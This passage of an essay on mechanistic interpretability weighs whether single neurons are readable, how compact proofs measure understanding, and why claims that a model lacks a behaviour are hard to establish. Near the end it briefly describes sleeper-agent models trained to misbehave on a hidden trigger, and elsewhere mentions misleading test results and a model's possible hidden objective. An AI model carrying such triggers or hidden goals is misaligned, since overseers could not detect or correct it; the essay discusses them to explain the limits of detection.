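Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, whose models don't use experts, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Both are much higher than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept (320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts). As inneratom-ai notes, their test also did not alter a shared expert that is always active.

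The number of neurons needed for each token rose about 20-fold between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, but their share of all neurons fell because the largest model has about 35 times as many in total. People would therefore have to read more neurons to explain one token of a larger model's output, though this doesn't contradict the claim that single neurons are readable.

Linsefors (2026, *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream is a list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. She argues that it needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but researchers would still have to deal with superposition when they study how information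 moves between layers.

Even without superposition, single neurons may be the wrong unit for some concepts. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, describes in *the world inside neural networks* how models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in loops, much as the networks for modular addition arrange numbers in a circle. A correct description of one neuron could leave out the loop.

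### What the company sells

Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026) reports that Goodfire sells interpretability tools to businesses and raised $150 million in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The company therefore has an interest in customers believing that models are readable. Cammarata and the technical paper's four other authors all work there, so the paper is not an independent check of his essay.

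Goodfire would have the same commercial interest if superposition were real and the company had the best way to deal with it. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an earlier interview with Goodfire's founder, introduced the company as having disentangled superposition. So the commercial motive is a reason to want outside replications, but it doesn't favour one theory of neurons over the other. People can browse the retrained image network and Goodfire's atlas of neurons, which should make replication easier.

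### Full access and a five-second answer

HeadTopics reports that Cammarata told MIT Technology Review he recognised the V shape in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. If he is right, the experts who misdescribed the neuron in 2020 had the data they needed. They could see the images and the weights, but they described the neuron by naming objects and didn't look for a shape. Researchers who studied modular multiplication had a similar problem when they put the numbers in the wrong order.

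But he found the new description by looking at the old pictures, so it was bound to fit them. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* shows how persuasive such a description can be. In the post's example, an imaginary neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things, and the explanation is that they all come from Italy. Many countries produce several of these things, and someone determined to find a link could probably have found another, even though readers may feel that Italy solves the puzzle. The Italian hypothesis would become believable if it correctly predicted that the neuron would respond to, for example, an Italian coffee machine but not a similar German one.

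By this standard, the images of the pool table and the flames give the V shape some support, though someone who already had the hypothesis may have chosen them. The car circuit has a more direct test, because researchers can look for a later neuron that takes the combination as input. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### Experiments that would decide

For the cat-and-car neuron, researchers could vary the shape and the object separately, by editing photographs so that only one of them changes. The three interpretations predict roughly these responses:

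| Image | Two unrelated features | V shape only | Cats and cars that share a V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat's face | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Cat's face with a rounded outline | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Car front with a rounded outline | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Plain V with no object | Weak | Strong | Moderate |

Most of the original pictures belong in the first row, so they couldn't settle the question. Other people should choose and edit the new images without knowing which ones excite the neuron.

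Researchers could also trace the signal back to earlier layers. If the neuron combines two unrelated features, one group of earlier neurons should drive its response to cats and another group should drive its response to cars. Silencing the first group would leave the response to cars mostly intact. If both responses instead depend on the same detectors for slanted edges, silencing those detectors should weaken both responses.

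To test superposition more generally, builders could train the same network many times from different random weights. If networks combine concepts arbitrarily, cats might share a neuron with cars in one run and with pianos in the next. If networks group similar things, whatever shares a neuron with cats should have something in common with them in every run, such as a pointed outline.

The audit of language models needs a control too. Researchers could make fake neurons by mixing the texts that most excite two randomly chosen real ones, then give the fakes to the same AI tools and human reviewers without saying which neurons are fake. If the reviewers found one main job in most of the fakes, the estimate of 90% would mostly reflect their skill at inventing a single job for unrelated texts. If they usually noticed the mixture, it would be much harder to argue that Cammarata's definition of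 a single job is too loose.

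## How much must be explained before a system is understood?

In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neuron poles in one open LLM have a single main job. That same month, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The two could agree about every neuron and still give these figures, because "understand" can mean anything from having a rough label for each part to being able to prove what the whole system will do.

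### Three tests

The philosopher Henk de Regt treats understanding as a skill. On his account, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. Someone who pictures a gas as moving particles can tell that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often.

A programmer who has read CompCert's multiplication rule passes this test. The programmer can predict that the compiler will turn multiplication by 12, which is 1100 in binary, into two shifts and an addition. People can make similar predictions about small parts of an LLM, but nobody can do so for everything the model does. For example, if Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, then damaging the last-digit path should produce answers that are close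 to 95 but often end in the wrong digit.

McCoy and colleagues' work is harder to classify. They predicted without calculation that GPT-4 would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text. So they understood a theory of how training shapes models, but that theory doesn't explain how GPT-4 counts.

Catherine Elgin, another philosopher, argues that understanding can rest on statements that aren't strictly true. Physicists understand real gases partly through the ideal gas, whose particles take up no space and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but at ordinary pressures the difference is usually too small to matter. Programmers likewise imagine a C program running one line after another, although an optimising compiler reorders and deletes much of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi side with stricter philosophers, who say that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp an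 accurate explanation of it.

Lindsey and colleagues' replacement model could provide understanding of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Elgin's standard, even though it imitates the original imperfectly. But it is hard to know when the imperfections matter. Physicists know that the ideal gas model is inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures, whereas interpretability researchers seldom know which inputs will make a simplified account of an LLM fail.

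Sharkey and colleagues judge knowledge of a network's mechanisms by whether people can use it to predict behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. Either use is enough. Anthropic's researchers reached a practical goal when they subtracted one direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and found that the model's test results were misleading. That would count as some understanding, although they couldn't have predicted what the model would do with arbitrary inputs.

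| Test | Compiler | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| De Regt: see typical consequences without exact calculation | Yes, for any rule that the person has studied | For a few mechanisms, such as adding two-digit numbers |
| Elgin: use a simplification that is close enough for the purpose | Yes, and programmers mostly know its limits | Sometimes, but the limits are mostly unknown |
| Sharkey and colleagues: predict behaviour or reach practical goals | Both | Some practical goals, but little prediction on unfamiliar inputs |

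The result of De Regt's test also depends on who takes it. When Carlini's agents finished their C compiler, perhaps no person could have passed the test for most of the code, because nobody had studied it.

### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

These tests don't give a number for how much must be explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the idea that understanding is closely related to compression, which might give one. For example, a physicist can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions with an equation and a starting position. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression isn't enough by itself, since people don't generally understand a file better after zipping it.

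Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Anyone can prove how accurate one of these networks is, without knowing its mechanism, by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Someone who knows the mechanism should be able to prove something similar with far less computation.

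The networks have a simple mechanism. Attention gives each number in the list a share of the network's focus, and a number that is larger by 1 gets about 3.4 times as much. In the difficult list 39, 39, 39, 40, the share that goes to the 40 is

3.4 / (3.4 + 1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 53%

The network then copies whatever it attends to into its answer. Copying is reliable for numbers of about 7 or more, and only about one list in 7,000 has a largest number below that.

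Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to write 102 proof strategies. Each one calculates a percentage that the network's true accuracy is guaranteed not to fall below. One strategy relies on attention averaging what it reads. In the list 12, 40, 3, 25, a mixture of 12 and 3 can't interfere with the right answer more than the worse of the two could alone. The proof therefore only needs to check simpler lists that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 3, 40, 3, 25. The number of cases then grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. If the network fails on one of the simpler lists, the proof has to count the original list as a failure too, even if the network gets it right.

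The shortest proofs avoid going through all 64³ combinations by taking the worst case for several parts of the network separately and adding up the results. The total can be much too pessimistic. Suppose that two parts each push the network towards the right answer. When the largest number is 50, they contribute 10 and 0, and when it is 12, they contribute 0 and 10. The total is 10 in both cases, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part gets 0 + 0, because it in effect assumes that the largest number is 12 and 50 at the same time.

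Gross and colleagues reduced this error by using knowledge of which parts hardly vary with which numbers. If the second part's contribution depends almost entirely on the largest number, they can average that contribution for each largest number and add the average to the first part's contribution before looking for the worst case. In the example, this gives 10.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The last column counts the numbers that the proof's assumptions leave undetermined. For a network treated as a black box, these are the scores of all 64 possible answers to each of the 16.8 million lists.

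| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it runs every list | 99.92% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| The network's main paths and the simpler lists | 95.31% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Detailed knowledge of the paths, with the averaging trick | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, without the trick | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

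With modest knowledge of the networks' mechanisms, they could prove an accuracy of at least 95.31% using about four million times less computation than the complete check. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowered the proven accuracy by 25 percentage points. The networks' actual accuracy was the same throughout, so the drop shows how much more the shorter proofs underestimated it.

The lost percentage points partly measure how true the explanation is. Some of the short proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number being attended to. This is nearly true, since the pattern for size is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, but it fits some networks better than others. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same type tended to guarantee more for the networks that the description fitted better.

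Proof length is still an odd measure of understanding in one respect, because in some strategies the guarantee fell to about 0.0003% although the description of the network was nearly as good as before. The proofs failed because no one could rule out that the small leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. De Regt would presumably say that someone who can explain how these networks find the largest number understands them. To pass the stricter test, the person must also explain why the errors don't combine this way. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of this that people could follow. They also admit that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

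### How far the proofs have scaled

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using compact proofs to judge any causal explanation of a network, regardless of how researchers found it. But people originally had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to produce a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for many layers.

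The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The procedure bounds the error of the crosscoder's description layer by layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer could multiply an error. If *K* were 2 and every layer added an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers would be 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, which is about a thousand times the error that each layer added. The real errors may largely cancel, but the bound must hold even if they don't. For the story-writing model, the researchers obtained meaningful bounds within single layers but not for the whole model.

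Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron together, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token, a crosscoder with the penalty retained 63% of its performance in the middle layer, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. The penalty should make shorter proofs easier, but it can make the crosscoder's description of the model less accurate.

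Other researchers prove less about larger systems. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that a finding about attention on one input still holds for a limited range of small changes to that input. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies descriptions of individual transformer blocks for a given set of prompts. Neither guarantee covers everything users might type. Gross and colleagues could run their model on every input, but this is impossible for an LLM, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

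### What a percentage can count

Newsroom America's summary of Hilton's estimate doesn't define what he counted. If he counted neurons, the estimate would mean that researchers understand fewer than one in 10,000. That would be hard to reconcile with the audits unless he requires much more than a correct label before he considers a neuron understood. He may well require more, since the Alignment Research Center funded Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs. The figure is more useful as an expert's judgment of how much remains to be done than as a measurement.

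Two reasonable measures can give very different percentages for how much of the same network is explained. Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs reduce the unexplained numbers from 1.1 billion to about 8,000. By that count the proofs explain 99.999% of the network, but they explain 70% if the measure is the accuracy they guarantee.

Nanda objects to the neuron audits because people may make sense of some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, is part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs and far more combinations of three or more. Most of these combinations probably do nothing special, but correct descriptions of all 307,200 neurons wouldn't reveal which ones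 do.

According to Newsroom America, Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. But he expects understanding to build on itself. In passages quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each placed piece limits where the others can go. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. Chris Olah, his co-author on the 2020 work, has been less hopeful. Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying that much of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

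### The cost of finding a circuit

A researcher who knows exactly what would count as an explanation still has to find one. Suppose a network has 50 parts and the researcher wants the smallest set that can do some job by itself. Each part is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets, about a million billion. Méloux and colleagues could check essentially every possible set only because their networks were small.

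A cleverer method might avoid checking them all, but computer scientists have proved that such methods have limits. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that studying a circuit would still be computationally hard if every practical obstacle were removed, even if an approximate answer were acceptable. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extend the analysis to many kinds of question that researchers ask about circuits. They find that many are intractable even for simple networks, meaning that no known method can avoid an explosion in running time on the hardest cases, though some more modest questions are manageable.

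*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves a similar result about circuits whose signals can travel in loops, as in brains. Finding the smallest set of neurons that can sustain a behaviour is at least as hard as any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. So is finding a set that is close to the smallest, within a margin that grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size. The theorem has less bearing on LLMs than the paper's title suggests, because even simulating such a circuit can be hard, whereas anyone with the weights can quickly run an LLM on a prompt.

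All these proofs are about the hardest networks someone could construct. Compiler writers face a similar limit. No program can decide in every case whether two programs do the same thing, yet Alive2 decides it for thousands of real functions. Trained networks may also be easier than the worst case. According to Adolfi and colleagues, the field's working hypothesis is that networks implement their abilities in small circuits. If that is true, the search for those circuits may often succeed, but nobody has shown whether LLMs are among the easier cases.

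Researchers can also accept a weaker standard of explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits that are provably minimal in a local sense, so a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network. One such circuit is enough for someone who wants a working explanation, but the method does not establish how many others there are.

### A cell with 149 unexplained genes

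Biologists have built a bacterium whose mechanism they only partly knew. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported JCVI-syn3.0, which had fewer genes than any organism known to grow and divide by itself in nature. They had synthesised its genome chemically, so they knew all of its roughly 531,000 letters, but they didn't know what 149 of its 473 genes did.

The researchers had first tried to design a minimal genome mostly from what biologists knew about genes, but the resulting cells didn't live. They then disrupted genes in an existing bacterium to find out which ones it needed, and learned that many genes the cell could survive without were still necessary for it to grow well. After three rounds of designing, building and testing, they had a living cell. Its genome kept 149 genes of unknown function because the experiments showed that the cell did badly without them.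 Ablation gives the same kind of knowledge about a neuron.

The unexplained share has since shrunk. In 2022, David Bianchi and colleagues put it at about 90 of the 452 protein-coding genes in JCVI-syn3A, a close relative of the original cell with some genes restored. The original cell grew into irregular shapes, and in 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues reported that putting back seven genes made it divide normally. The functions of five of the seven were unknown, so the researchers could fix the cell's division without knowing how most of the repair worked.

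Biologists have an advantage over LLM researchers because genes are fairly natural parts and often resemble genes already studied in other species. LLM researchers first have to decide what a model's parts are, but they can repeat an experiment exactly and in seconds, which nobody can do with a living cell. Even for a cell with 473 genes and a complete sequence, biologists needed years to explain some of the genes.

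### When part of the mechanism is enough

Partial knowledge is enough to repair the cell's division, and it can be similarly useful with networks. Sharkey and colleagues mention an image model that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Someone who knows only this can predict that the model will do worse on photographs of fish in open water, and can improve it by adding pictures of fish with no hands in view to its training data. They don't need to know how the model recognises elephants to do either.

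DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes a similar approach, as do engineers who work around a compiler's known faults. If understanding required a complete explanation, most of biology and much of engineering would not count as understood.

Partial knowledge is also enough to establish that a network contains some mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model can find a capital by way of the state, even if we understand nothing else about it. The claim that it finds Austin *only* by way of Texas is harder to establish, because a single other route anywhere in the network would make it false. The researchers' graph contained such a route, a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

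### Claims that something is absent

"The model uses no other route", "the model will never help someone build a weapon" and "the model has no hidden objective" are all claims about everything in the network. To support them, people need to know something about the parts they haven't explained.

The proofs about the largest number show that even a good explanation can leave many cases uncovered. A guarantee of 95.31% doesn't cover the other 4.69% of lists, or roughly 787,000. The average network fails on only about 13,000 lists, but someone who had only the proof couldn't rule out any particular wrong answer on any of the 787,000. That may not matter if users send lists at random, but it matters a great deal if someone is searching for a list that makes the network fail, or if somebody planted the failure.

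Researchers have planted such failures in language models by training them to behave normally until a certain trigger appears in the prompt. These models are called sleeper agents. An account of how such a model handles ordinary prompts could be correct and still leave out the trigger. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports early signs that unusual interactions between features could help to detect sleeper agents. Such a method would help people find some hidden behaviours, but when it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably it has found behaviours known to be present.

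Removing knowledge raises the same problem. Even if developers delete a dangerous recipe from the place where a model seems to store it, another part of the model may still be able to supply it, as the puzzling edits that Quanta Magazine describes suggest. Tests can add some support to the claim that the knowledge is gone, within the limits of any finite number of tests.

People can sometimes prove that a system lacks a behaviour while understanding very little of how the system works. In CompCert, unproved code chooses the register assignments, and a verified checker rejects any that conflict. Similarly, the software around an LLM can block a particular token, so its developers know that the model will never print that token, whatever its weights are.

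This works because the rule about registers and the blocked token are both exact. Nobody has an exact definition of deception or dangerous advice that a small program could check in every reply. A company that wants to claim its model never deceives users would therefore need an account of the model that covers all its inputs, including the combinations of neurons nobody has looked at. Compact proofs don't yet provide such an account, even for a model that writes simple stories.
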